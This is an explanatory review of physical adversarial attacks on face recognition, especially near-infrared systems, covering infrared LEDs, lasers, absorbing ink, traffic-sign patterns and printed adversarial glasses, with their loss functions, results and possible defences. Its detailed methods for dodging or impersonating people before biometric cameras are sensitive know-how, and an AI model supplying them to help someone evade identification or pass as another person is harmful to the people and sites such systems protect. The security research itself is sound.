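# Human-Imperceptible Physical Attacks on Near-Infrared Face Recognition

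## How near-infrared face recognition works and why it was expected to resist attack

Near-infrared face recognition identifies people from photographs taken under light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. The camera has its own lamps, usually with a wavelength of about 850 nanometres (nm), so it works in a dark room without a visible flash. Many phones and some laptops use such a camera to check the user's face, as Erickson notes in *The Invisible World of Near-Infrared Authentication*, and security cameras use the same light at night.

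Researchers have looked for physical objects and materials that make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer without alerting people nearby. Near-infrared (NIR) systems offer an unusual opportunity for this because their cameras can detect marks on the skin that people can't see. Even so, the literature long treated NIR recognition as probably harder to fool than visible-light (VIS) recognition. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how the system illuminates a face, captures its image and decides whose it is.

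### From the lamp to a grey image

The human eye responds to wavelengths from about 380 nm to a little over 700 nm. Near infrared begins where visible light ends, but its upper limit varies by convention. Erickson puts it at 1,400 nm, while Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), put it at about 2,500 nm. The difference doesn't matter for face recognition because the lamps emit light close to 850 nm, and the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras respond well at that wavelength.

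A typical capture device is simple. *NIR Face Databases* (2016) describes one that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) built for its face recordings, with 18 light-emitting diodes, an NIR camera and a colour camera. A long-pass filter blocks visible light and passes near infrared, so a desk lamp to one side of the face, which would leave half of it in shadow in a colour photograph, has little effect on the NIR image. The sensor records mostly the device's own light reflected from the face.

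For each pixel the brightness is roughly a product, summed over all wavelengths:

brightness ≈ lamp output × reflectance of the surface × filter transmission × sensor response

A colour camera forms this sum three times, with a red, a green and a blue response. Under a narrow lamp at 850 nm, the three sums are practically equal. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared the sensitivity curves of three colour cameras and found that each camera's red, green and blue curves nearly coincide in the near infrared. Even a colour sensor therefore produces a grey image under such a lamp, and one number per pixel is enough to describe it.

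Thermal infrared imaging is a different technique from NIR imaging. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records heat that the body emits, most strongly at wavelengths near 9 or 10 micrometres, more than ten times those of an NIR lamp. Changes in visible light hardly affect either kind of image, and the review *Infrared Face Recognition* (2014) gives this as a main attraction of infrared imagery in general. Methods of attacking thermal cameras do not carry over to NIR cameras. Niu and colleagues list earlier attacks on thermal cameras that used glowing bulbs, insulating clothing, and warming or cooling pastes, all of which alter the heat that reaches the camera. An attack on an NIR camera has to alter reflected light or add light of its own.

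### Why a material can be clear to the eye and dark to the camera

A surface can reflect different wavelengths differently, so its reflectance at 550 nm does not determine its reflectance at 850 nm. Niu and colleagues sampled 50 reflectance spectra from each of two scenes. The spectra differed widely across the visible range but were nearly the same around 850 nm, which is why patterned clothes tend to look plain and pale in night-time surveillance images. In the same study, black retro-reflective tape, which sends light back towards its source, appeared as bright in photographs as tape of any other colour.

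Skin also looks different between the bands. According to Erickson, haemoglobin, the pigment in blood, absorbs less red light when it carries oxygen than when it doesn't, but more light from about 850 nm upwards. Tissue also scatters light strongly, and water absorbs more of it as the wavelength increases. These effects combine in ways that are hard to predict from the absorption curves. Based on haemoglobin alone, Erickson expected veins to look brighter than the surrounding tissue between 900 and 1,000 nm, but they looked darker in his photographs.

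*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a transparent infrared-absorbing ink on skin to exploit the difference between what people see and what the camera records. The ink lets visible light through but absorbs part of the NIR light that would otherwise return to the camera. Light crosses the film twice, on its way to the skin and back, so the loss compounds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a film passes 97% of visible light and 30% of light at 850 nm. After two crossings, 94% of the visible light remains (0.97 × 0.97) and 9% of the near infrared (0.30 × 0.30). A bystander would have trouble seeing a patch 6% darker than its surroundings, while the camera would record a nearly black one. This calculation ignores light reflected from the film's surface, which would brighten the patch in both bands.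 Xie and colleagues report no measured spectrum for their ink or for skin, so the strength of the effect has to be judged from their photographs and attack results.

### From the image to a name

The software first finds the face, turns it to a standard position and crops it; Cohen and Sharif used crops of 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network then converts the crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers that training has arranged so that two pictures of one person give similar lists. To compare the new image (the probe) with an enrolled image (one member of the gallery), the system computes the cosine similarity of their vectors *p* and *g*:

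cos(*p*, *g*) = (*p* · *g*) / (|*p*| |*g*|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge, whatever their lengths.

Most research on attacks uses an NIR image as the probe and ordinary visible-light portraits as the gallery. As George and Marcel (2025) point out in *The Invisible Threat*, this cross-spectral matching lets an organisation that already holds colour portraits add NIR cameras without enrolling everybody again. However, the same face has different contrasts in each band, so a network trained only on colour photographs may place its NIR and visible images far apart in the feature space. Some systems translate the NIR image into an artificial visible one before comparing. Others train the network to map both kinds of image to the same region of the feature space.

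Take a gallery of three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, and let Anna stand before the camera. All similarities in this table are invented.

| Anna's probe | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Similarity to Clara | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Anna |
| Dodging attack | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | Ben |
| Impersonation of Clara | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.41 | Clara |

Under top-1 identification, the system names the person with the highest similarity score. Anna dodges recognition as soon as anyone else scores higher than she does, so Ben's lead of 0.03 is enough. To impersonate Clara, Anna would need Clara's score to be higher than both Ben's and her own, so the probe in the dodging row would have failed.

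Many deployed systems also set a threshold and reject any probe whose score falls below it. George and Marcel set theirs so that only 0.1% of comparisons between different people would pass. In the invented example, a system with a threshold of 0.50 would accept the untreated Anna and reject both attack probes. That would stop an impersonator at a locked door, but it would let a wanted person go unrecognized by a camera searching a crowd.

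### The models and the face collections

Four recognition models recur in the NIR experiments. LightCNN is a compact network trained on visible-light faces converted to grey, so it takes one channel. LightCNN-DVG is LightCNN trained further on artificially generated pairs of NIR and visible images, so that it represents two images of the same person similarly and images of different people differently. For LightCNN-Rob, a defended version, Cohen and Sharif trained LightCNN-DVG further on faces partly covered by rectangles with adversarial patterns, a defence that Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik had designed against physical attacks. ResNeSt is a larger general-purpose network trained on colour faces, so it expects three channels. Users of such networks usually copy the single NIR channel three times, as George and Marcel did with theirs.

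Without any attack, Cohen and Sharif measured top-1 accuracies of 98.27% for LightCNN, 99.80% for LightCNN-DVG, 99.56% for LightCNN-Rob and 91.10% for ResNeSt. ResNeSt turns out to be easy to mislead, but it already misidentifies about one probe in eleven when no one is attacking it.

The images come mainly from three collections. *The CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 Face Database* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2013) introduced CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0, which covers 725 people in four recording sessions. Its usual test compares about 6,000 NIR probe images with a gallery of 358 visible-light portraits, one per person. BUAA-VisNir contains visible and NIR pictures of 150 people, taken simultaneously under controlled changes in lighting. Oulu-CASIA contains videos of 80 people acting out six facial expressions under three kinds of lighting.

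These datasets are small by the standards of face recognition. *DBLFace* (2020) reports that CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 has 17,580 images, all from a constrained setting, while visible-light collections have millions. It describes the CASIA images as insufficient for training. This is why all the NIR models described above began as visible-light models.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses *f*(*x*) for the label that a classifier *f* assigns to an image *x*. The attacker seeks a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), while the pixel values, taken together, change very little.

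Physical attacks on faces usually drop the limit on how much each pixel can change. Cohen and Sharif let the pixels change by any amount, as long as the change stays inside the area that an accessory covers. In the NIR setting, "human-imperceptible" therefore means that nobody who looks at the person in visible light notices the alteration, though it may be obvious in the image that the model receives.

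Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the complete model and can compute its gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel raises or lowers the score. In a score-based black-box attack, they can only submit images and read the identities and scores that come back. In a decision-based attack, they see only the identity. A transfer attack needs no access to the target, because the attacker computes the alteration on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. White-box results matter even where no real attacker would have the model, because they show whether a defence can withstand an opponent with full knowledge of it.

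In this literature, "robustness" can describe a model that resists attack or an attack that keeps working when the head turns, the distance changes or the print fades. High robustness may therefore be good or bad for security, depending on whether a paper is describing the model or the attack.

### Two arguments for the safety of near infrared

NIR images vary less than colour images when conditions change. They also have fewer dimensions, and earlier work had linked the number of dimensions to susceptibility to attack. Cohen and Sharif therefore called it plausible that NIR face recognition systems would be harder to evade. They ran the first test of this in 2023, and their printed glasses misled every model they tried. Xie and colleagues repeated both points about NIR images in 2025. George and Marcel found that many authors also assumed NIR systems inherently resist attacks using prints,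 screens and masks, though nobody had rigorously examined that assumption.

If the lamp is always the same and always in front of the face, the model does not have to learn to correct for shadows, and images of the same person should lie close together and apart from images of other people. But the lighting is less steady outdoors. CASIA describes its diodes as strong enough for indoor use, and sunlight contains plenty of near infrared that a long-pass filter does not block. When Erickson photographed hands outdoors through NIR filters, glare often hid the veins.

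A model that is stable under changes in ambient light may still fail under attack, because an attacker deliberately picks the disturbance that the model handles worst. Niu and colleagues argue that low variation in NIR images could even make a model more vulnerable. A model trained only on such images has not learned to cope with more variation, so a few unexpected dark or bright areas may upset it. They made this argument about detecting whole human bodies, where most of the lost variation is in clothing, and they did not run a matched comparison of a colour and an NIR model, so for faces it is only a reasonable conjecture. Still, the low variation in NIR images can be used to predict either robustness or vulnerability, so it can hardly prove either.

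A network receives an image as a list of numbers, and the image's dimension is the length of that list. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers in one channel and 150,528 in three. The argument from dimensions is that an attacker with fewer numbers to adjust has fewer combinations to search for a harmful one.

Both NIR papers cite *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) for this link, but it gives the argument little support. It considers a network that sorts inputs into *m* classes and is piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves as a linear formula within each of many small regions. If all but about *m* inputs are held fixed, the free inputs match the *m* output scores in number, so one can normally solve, region by region, for the changes that move the scores along a path to any chosen values. The number of pixels that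 an attacker must alter therefore depends on the number of classes. The total number of inputs only has to be much larger than *m*, and it still is after two colour channels are removed from a face image.

Their own experiment used single-channel images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each and ten classes. Changing one fixed set of 11 pixels could turn a "7" into any other digit. However, the analysis allows pixel values of any size, including values beyond black and white that no print or ink could produce. The result therefore gives no support to the idea that using one channel makes NIR recognition strong, though it does not show that NIR recognition is weak.

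A theorem by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, has dimension in the formula itself. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give it, with *n* numbers per image scaled from 0 to 1 and an allowed mean squared change γ, the probability that an image is already misclassified or can be made so is at least

1 − *U* · e^(−π*n*γ) / (2π√(*n*γ))

*U* is the highest density that the class of images reaches anywhere in the space of possible images, and the model must assign less than half of that space to the class. If *U* = 1, the images are spread evenly over the whole space, and γ = 0.0001 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. With these values, *n*γ is about 5 for the single-channel crop and the bound already exceeds 0.9999999, so using three channels could barely raise it.

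Real images are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space their image classes fill and found that this volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. *U* then becomes so large that the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data, more than its dimension, is the main cause of susceptibility.

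Measurements do show that dimension affects vulnerability, though the effect of a threefold change is modest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same pictures at several sizes. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, a 39-fold rise in dimension, the squared change needed to fool the most robust models in 90% of cases fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on pictures from image generators. If the trend also held for channels, which they did not test, dropping from three channels to one would raise the required squared change by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.5. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the vulnerability of common networks before training grows with the square root of the dimension, which would make three channels about 1.7 times as vulnerable as one. In its experiments,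 a form of training against attacks seemed to remove this dependence.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports tests on small pictures of digits and objects resized to different sizes. Robustness fell as the images grew, but for all the attacks except one, it also fell when the images became too small.

Models with smaller inputs are still easy to fool. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, about as many as the single-channel face crops of 112 by 112 that George and Marcel used. At that size, changes averaging less than one grey level per value made an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassify at least 90% of the food photographs it had originally classified correctly. Those changes were made digitally, with full knowledge of the model, and could alter every pixel. An attacker using ink or paper can alter only part of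 the face, and much less precisely, but the same limits apply to attacks on colour systems.

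## Invisible light against ordinary cameras, 2018 to 2025

The first attacks with invisible light targeted ordinary colour cameras rather than NIR cameras. Colour camera sensors also respond to near infrared, so a lamp that looks dark to a bystander can put a bright patch in the photograph.

Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen proposed using infrared light against face recognition in 2012. Their resulting device, Privacy Visor, was a pair of glasses with infrared light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that shone towards the camera to stop software from finding a face in the picture. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues ran two newer face detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on the attack images from the Privacy Visor paper, and both found the faces. The team didn't rebuild the glasses, so a brighter version might still work, but the original images no longer demonstrate a working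 attack.

### Spots of light on the face

Enough glare will hide a face from a detector, but impersonating someone requires the light to fall in the right places. For *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) mounted infrared LEDs under the peak of a cap, pointed them at the wearer's face, and wrote a program to calculate where the spots of light should go.

This is a white-box attack, which Zhou and colleagues considered realistic because developers often use a published network instead of training their own. They attacked Google's FaceNet, which compares two faces by the squared distance between their feature vectors, and they counted a squared distance below 1.242 as a match. FaceNet scales every vector to length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*p*, *g*) and the threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.38.

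An optimiser that could change any pixel would produce patterns that no lamp can make. Zhou and colleagues therefore let theirs change only the settings of simulated light spots. Each spot has a centre (two coordinates), a width σ and a strength *s*. At a distance *r* from the centre, it brightens the image by roughly

*s* · e^(−*r*² / 2σ²)

One more number scales all the spots together, so the optimiser has 21 numbers to adjust for five spots. The program adds the spots to a photograph of the attacker, computes the distance to a photograph of the target, and uses the gradient to reduce that distance. Zhou and colleagues conceded that having so few numbers makes a successful pattern harder to find than in attacks that control every pixel, but they believed it also makes the pattern more tolerant of errors on a real face.

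They kept the colour of the spots fixed. When they photographed a face with and without an infrared spot, the light raised blue values most and green values least, which gives a purple tint. Since the sensor's three response curves nearly coincide at 850 nm, the tint probably comes from the camera's white balance, which usually amplifies blue and red more than green.

For the physical test, one volunteer tried to impersonate four people from LFW, a public collection of face photographs from the web. Zhou and colleagues picked the four at random from those whose distance to the volunteer was already below 1.4. The volunteer had up to ten minutes per target to adjust the lamps.

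| Target | Distance before the attack | Distance the optimiser predicted | Distance with real lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.366 | 1.192 | 1.078 |
| 2 | 1.329 | 1.124 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 1.335 | 0.988 | 1.081 |
| 4 | 1.272 | 0.947 | 1.235 |

All four final distances are below 1.242, so FaceNet would have accepted the volunteer as any of the four targets. The predictions were unreliable. For target 4, the optimiser predicted that the distance would drop by 0.325, but the real lamps lowered it by 0.037, leaving it less than 0.01 below the threshold. For target 1, the real lamps lowered the distance more than predicted, probably because the volunteer kept adjusting them by hand while watching the distance on a screen.

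An attacker with a copy of the network could make these adjustments at home but would then have to keep the lamps in place until he reached the camera. The test also favoured the attack by measuring the distance to the same photograph of the target that the optimiser had used, while a real system would probably hold a different one.

The evidence for dodging is weaker. The volunteer turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds, and the face-detection software found no face in any frame. Zhou and colleagues base their reported 100% success rate on this clip alone. They describe no clip with the lamps off, which would have shown how often the software missed the face just because the head was turned.

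They tested so little because, by their estimate, the LEDs put about 2,100 watts per square metre on the skin, roughly 50% more than sunlight. They limited the experimenter to one minute of exposure at a time, with five minutes' rest in between, and did not recruit a larger group.

The abstract's success rate of "over 70%" comes from a simulation. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of three attackers and ran the optimiser against the photographs in LFW, grouped by their original distance from each attacker and excluding those beyond 1.7. Depending on the attacker, the optimiser found a pattern that brought the distance below the threshold for 73–76% of photographs between 1.242 and 1.4, 47–48% between 1.4 and 1.55, and 14–19% between 1.55 and 1.7.

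This search used only simulated infrared spots. Its percentages measure how often a suitable arrangement of spots exists in simulation, and the table above shows how much a real arrangement can differ from a simulated one. The spots shortened the distance by 0.23 on average, so even in simulation the attack works mainly against people whom FaceNet already places fairly close to the attacker.

### A laser pattern in the lens

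AGILE, an attack by Wang and colleagues, shines a small laser from a pair of glasses into the camera lens instead of onto the face. Laser light has almost a single wavelength, so parts of the beam that take slightly different paths through the camera's lenses interfere with each other. They form bright bands where the paths differ by a whole number of wavelengths and cancel where they differ by half a wavelength more. In the photograph, a bright dot surrounded by rings appears over the face. The dot can saturate some pixels, and the rings raise the red values of others and make the face look blurred.

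The outcome depends on the laser's strength. A weak beam can shift the feature vector enough to match somebody else's. A stronger one hides features required to recognise the attacker, and at the highest strengths the software no longer detects a face.

Wang and colleagues first measured how well trial and error works. Five attackers each tried 190 laser strengths against FaceNet, and on average 18 of the strengths, or 9.4%, stopped the system from recognising them. Impersonating a chosen person was far harder. Fifteen attackers tried all 190 strengths against each of five targets, for a total of 2,850 attempts per target. They succeeded 22 times against one target, 17 and 6 times against two others, and never against the remaining two. The highest success rate was below 1%, and working through the settings took almost five minutes on average.

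AGILE replaces most of this trial and error with simulation. A model of the interference predicts the ring pattern for a given laser power, and the software blends the pattern into photographs of possible attackers. It then runs the blended images through the recognition network to find the laser powers that should work. For impersonation, it also searches for promising pairs of attacker and target. To save computation, it first discards some pairs by comparing which parts of the two faces contribute to their similarity in the network. The physical attack then uses only the most promising attackers and a narrow range of laser powers.

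With this preparation, Wang and colleagues report success rates such as 80% within about eight seconds. The difference between that figure and the 0–0.77% from trial and error reflects the choice of attacker as well as laser strength, because the simulation also recommends who should carry out the attack. A high rate for recommended attackers does not mean that anyone could pass as any target. For two of the five targets, none of the 15 attackers could pass at any strength. Attackers could use the simulation there mainly to decide not to try, or to recruit someone who looks more like the target.

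Impersonating any enrolled user is much easier than impersonating a specific one. In real tests on a system with 1,000 enrolled users, each of the 15 attackers matched at least one user. In simulation, with 15 laser settings, the attackers matched 722, 370 or 181 users, depending on which of three distance measures the system used. The operator's choice of measure and threshold can therefore change the number of users the attackers can match about fourfold, with the same camera and attack.

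The full simulation is a white-box method that requires the database of enrolled faces, the networks and the camera's parameters. Wang and colleagues also tested grey-box attackers, who know the database but not the networks, and black-box attackers, who know neither. They report that AGILE was effective in both settings, including against commercial recognition models. An attacker without the target's network can't check in advance which pairs will work.

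For AGILE, Wang and colleagues also assume a face 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera, a laser pointing straight at the lens, and a system that keeps taking pictures until it identifies someone. These conditions fit an unattended door terminal better than a surveillance camera across a street. The researchers considered lasers of 685 and 785 nm, but only the 785 nm laser is outside the visible range.

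They objected that Invisible Mask's simulated images did not look much like the physical ones, that nobody had checked the large simulation with physical attacks, and that strong LEDs about three inches from the eyes are a health risk. They also classed its dodging test as denial of service, because the system found no face at all. Unlike dodging, denial of service does not open a gate that requires a detected face that is not on a blocklist.

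These objections are fair, and the distances in the table above support the first two. Wang and colleagues are less fair in counting the impersonations as untargeted. By their own definition, a targeted attack makes the system recognise the attacker as a selected person, and Zhou and colleagues selected four people in advance and computed a separate pattern for each. The targets Zhou and colleagues chose were easy, but AGILE's best results also come from searching for easy pairs.

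### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Some of the most detailed measurements of how infrared light affects colour cameras come from studies of traffic signs. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared lamp at a sign through a transparent film with a pattern of small squares. The squares block the infrared from parts of the sign, so a camera without an infrared filter records a patchwork of normal and discoloured areas, while a driver sees an ordinary sign.

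To simulate this, Zimmer and colleagues needed to know what a colour photograph would look like with the lamp on. For each colour channel *c* they used

IR*c* = VIS*c* + ρ*c* · VIS*r*

VIS*c* is the channel's value in ambient light, VIS*r* is the red value of the same pixel, and ρ*c* is a factor that measures how strongly the lamp affects the channel. The researchers estimated the factors from pairs of photographs taken with and without the lamp. The factors shrink as ambient light increases, because the lamp's power is constant and so adds a smaller share of the total. The red value stands in for the sign's infrared reflectance, which a colour photograph does not record separately.

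The search for a pattern is a score-based black-box attack. The program moves some of the squares at random, submits the new image to the classifier, and keeps the change if the scores move toward the attacker's goal. For the physical tests, it averages over random changes in viewing angle, distance, brightness, alignment and blur so that the pattern does not depend on a single view.

The simulation underestimated the method's success rate. When Zimmer and colleagues applied the method to real photographs of signs under infrared light, it succeeded every time, compared with 88–94% of the time on simulated ones. Their simulation therefore predicts physical results better than the one behind Invisible Mask, at least for flat signs, though this may not hold for faces, which are curved and move.

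The attack worked much less well in bright ambient light. In simulations on German signs, it made a speed limit sign look like the lowest speed limit in 96.1% of images at 10 lux, which is close to darkness, in 92.5% at 2,000 lux, and in fewer than half at 5,000 lux. Making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign was harder and worked in 76.4% of images even at 10 lux.

The physical tests used ten patterns for each kind of attack, at about 1,000 lux. All ten patterns of every kind worked indoors, and eight to ten worked outdoors in the main scenarios. Zimmer and colleagues then moved the camera 4 to 9 metres in front of the sign, at viewing angles from 10 to 27 degrees, and average success stayed above 90% at almost every position. It fell at one position where the steeper angle and longer distance made the reflected infrared less visible, and at longer distances close to the line of the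 sign, where reflections of the lamp became prominent. From a car at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack misled the system in roughly 80–99% of video frames.

These rates apply to dim conditions. Their lamp produced clearly visible patterns only in ambient light up to about 1,100 lux, while outdoor daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. Zhou and colleagues likewise expected that a wearer outdoors would need more or stronger LEDs, which would also increase the exposure of the wearer's skin and eyes.

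Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack. Ordinary signs contain few separate shapes, and the infrared squares add many. The detector counts the shapes with Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, and raises an alarm above a chosen number. On 54 normal and 400 attacked images from static scenes, it raised no false alarms and missed 2.05% of the attacks. Its F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 99%.

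On images from the moving car, the F1-score fell to 85%. The detector still rejected only about 3% of normal images, but it missed a quarter of the attacked ones, probably because distant signs are small and hard to divide into shapes. It was more effective than blurring the image or training the classifier on attacked images, which left the attack working in more than 60% of digital tests.

Even the 99% may be too high, because Zimmer and colleagues chose the threshold using images from the same experiments and did not test an attacker who tries to use fewer shapes. The method would also need new evidence before it could be used on faces, because hair, glasses, beards and shadows all add shapes to a normal face image, while an attack with three soft spots of light adds very few.

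### Which of these could affect a near-infrared face camera

A filter that blocks infrared and passes visible light is a simple remedy for colour cameras. Zimmer and colleagues note that such a filter hides their patterns from the classifier completely. Many cameras already have one, and Erickson had to remove his camera's filter to photograph hands in near infrared. But these filters don't always block all infrared. Zhou and colleagues tested the cameras in the laptops and phones around them, and all of them responded to infrared.

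Some manufacturers leave out the infrared-blocking filter on purpose, because car cameras have to pick up lane markings and dark roads, and security cameras often use infrared lamps at night. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the sign considerably harder to recognise in natural light.

An infrared-blocking filter might protect a phone's colour camera from Invisible Mask, but an NIR face camera can't use one because it would also block the light from the camera's own lamps. The NIR camera's long-pass filter blocks only visible light, so the 850 nm light from Invisible Mask's LEDs would pass through and appear as bright grey spots.

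The long-pass filter would keep out a 685 nm laser. The 785 nm laser from AGILE and the 808 nm lamp that Zimmer and colleagues used are harder to block because they lie close to the edge of the band that an 850 nm camera needs. Erickson found that his visible-blocking filters greatly reduced light below their rated wavelength but did not cut it off sharply. Even a small fraction of a laser beam pointed directly into the lens could leave a visible mark. *Omni-Angle Assault* (2025) moves the hat-mounted design to ultraviolet light, which a visible-blocking filter should also keep out if it blocks all wavelengths shorter than near infrared.

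These experiments do not show whether the light would change the result of NIR face recognition. They targeted colour cameras, and an NIR camera's own lamps would compete with the attacker's light. A pattern that works against FaceNet may also have little effect on a network trained for cross-spectral matching.

A camera that controls its own lamps has a further option. It can take one frame with the lamps on and another with them off, and subtract the second from the first. Let *r* be the reflectance of a patch of skin, *L* the light from the camera's lamps, *A* all other light on the face, including the attacker's, and *B* any light that shines directly into the lens. Then

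lit frame = *r*(*L* + *A*) + *B*

unlit frame = *rA* + *B*

difference = *rL*

Subtracting a frame taken with the camera's lamps off from one taken with them on removes the attacker's light, whether it falls on the face or goes into the lens. Suppose a cheek reflects half the light, the lamps supply 100 units and the room supplies 20. The cheek measures 60 with the lamps on and 10 with them off, a difference of 50. If an LED adds 60 units to the light on the cheek in both frames, the measurements rise to 90 and 40, and the difference is still 50. Zhou and colleagues used the same method to isolate the attack's light, subtracting a photograph with their LEDs off from one with them on.

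Subtraction works only if the attacker's light stays the same in both frames, so light that flickers in step with the camera's lamps would remain after subtraction. The face must also hardly move between the frames, and the sensor's output must rise in proportion to the light. A laser that saturates a pixel in both frames violates this last condition. The difference between the two values is then zero, so the bright dot becomes a black one.

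The unlit frame is still useful even then. Indoors, with visible light blocked, it should usually be nearly dark, so a bright spot or set of rings in it is a reason to reject the image. Sunlight and incandescent lamps would make this check less reliable.

Subtraction does not remove the effect of a material that absorbs infrared, because the material changes *r* itself. If an absorbing ink lowers the cheek's reflectance from 0.5 to 0.1, the values in the two frames are 12 and 2, and the difference falls from 50 to 10, so the dark patch remains in the image. The pattern on the printed glasses that Cohen and Sharif used against NIR recognition would also remain, because it works by reflecting the camera's own light.

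## Printed glasses against near-infrared recognition, 2023

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues introduced printed glasses with colour-patterned frames to attack visible-light recognition. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the frames fooled models that recognised five people from the researchers' laboratory and five celebrities.

Cohen and Sharif adapted the attack to NIR and presented it at ESORICS 2023, a computer security conference. As far as they knew, it was the first physical attack demonstrated on NIR face recognition. The attacker only wears the frames, without altering the surroundings or the image file. The attacker also has a complete copy of the model, which Cohen and Sharif suggest could be a published network or a stolen private one.

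The researchers chose glasses after testing other accessories on stored images. Stickers allowed impersonation in 58.43% of attempts against LightCNN-DVG, compared with about 91% for glasses. The patterns generated for face masks contained odd facial features that would attract attention.

### What the program maximises

Let *s*(*c*) be the cosine similarity between the altered NIR image and the gallery portrait of person *c*. For dodging, the program looks for grey values on the frames that make this number as large as possible:

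dodging loss = −α · *s*(attacker) + β · max *s*(*c*)

The maximum covers everyone in the gallery except the attacker. The α term rewards a low similarity to the attacker's own portrait, and the β term rewards a high similarity to whichever other person is currently closest. Cohen and Sharif set α and β to 1, so the loss is the second similarity minus the first, and the attack succeeds once the loss is above zero.

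The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the program computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then adjusts the pixel slightly in that direction. It changes only the glasses frames, which cover 8% of the face crop, or about 4,000 of 50,176 pixels.

Two simpler versions of the dodging loss also succeeded on every stored image, but with smaller leads. Using only the α term gave an average lead of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the full version. Choosing the closest stranger before the search and keeping that person throughout gave 0.30, probably because someone else often becomes a better match as the image changes.

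For impersonation, the target has to beat the whole gallery:

impersonation loss = α · *s*(target) − β · *s*(attacker) − γ · *H*

*H* = (1/*k*) · Σ max(0, *s*(*c*) − *s*(target) + τ)

Here α and β are both 6, γ is 15, and the sum covers all *k* people in the gallery. *H* is the "high-margin" term. A person adds nothing to it if the target leads them by at least τ, which Cohen and Sharif set to 0.2. Otherwise, the person adds τ minus the target's lead.

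In the invented example from the first section, Anna impersonated Clara with similarities of 0.41 to Clara, 0.34 to Ben and 0.30 to herself. The attack had succeeded, but the search would continue because Ben's entry still adds 0.13 to the sum and Anna's adds 0.09. Clara's own entry is always 0.2, so it has no effect. If Anna printed the glasses at this point and small printing errors lowered her similarity to Clara by 0.08, Clara's score would fall to 0.33 and the system would identify her as Ben. If Clara had led Ben by 0.2 before printing, the same errors would have left Clara ahead by 0.12.

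On stored images, adding the high-margin term *H* to the α and β terms raised the impersonation success rate against LightCNN-DVG from 72.07% to 91.01%. Attacks that only raised similarity to the target, ignoring the attacker's own identity and third parties, succeeded 84.37% of the time. Pushing the image away from the attacker's identity therefore seems to reduce success unless the attack also limits similarity to third parties.

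The term does not guarantee a lead of 0.2. *H* is an average over about 360 people, so a single rival has a weight of only about 0.04 (15/361), while similarity to the target has a weight of 6. The term is therefore strong when many people score close to the target but weak when only one rival remains. The published margins for impersonation compare the target only with the attacker's true identity, so we can't tell from them how far the target led the runner-up. Cohen and Sharif did not report printing any glasses designed without the term, so its benefit after printing is plausible but unmeasured.

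These losses also use the gallery portraits, which a copy of the network would not include. This is less of an obstacle for dodging, because the α term needs only the attacker's own portrait and already worked on every stored image.

### From calculated pixels to printed frames

A pattern that works in a file may fail on paper. Cohen and Sharif made three additions to the search to reduce this risk.

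The program penalises rough patterns because sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels are hard to print and photograph accurately. The penalty, called total variation, is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and minimising it produces soft blotches instead of speckle. A single jump from grey level 40 to 180 adds 140², or 19,600, to the sum, while seven steps of 20 add 7 × 20², or 2,800.

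It also penalises greys that the printer can't produce. When Cohen and Sharif photographed printed greys with an NIR camera, the results covered only levels 40 to 180 out of 255. The penalty for a pixel of level *v* is

max(0, 40 − *v*) + max(0, *v* − 180)

so a pixel at 100 costs nothing and a pixel at 200 costs 20. Within this range, the photographed level rose roughly in proportion to the printed one, which made the remaining difference easy to correct.

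Two numbers were enough in NIR, but colour printing is more complicated because each printable colour combines red, green and blue values. The 2016 method scored pixels against a set of such combinations. For a later version of the visible-light glasses, described in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed and photographed all 16.8 million combinations to find out which colours their printer could reproduce.

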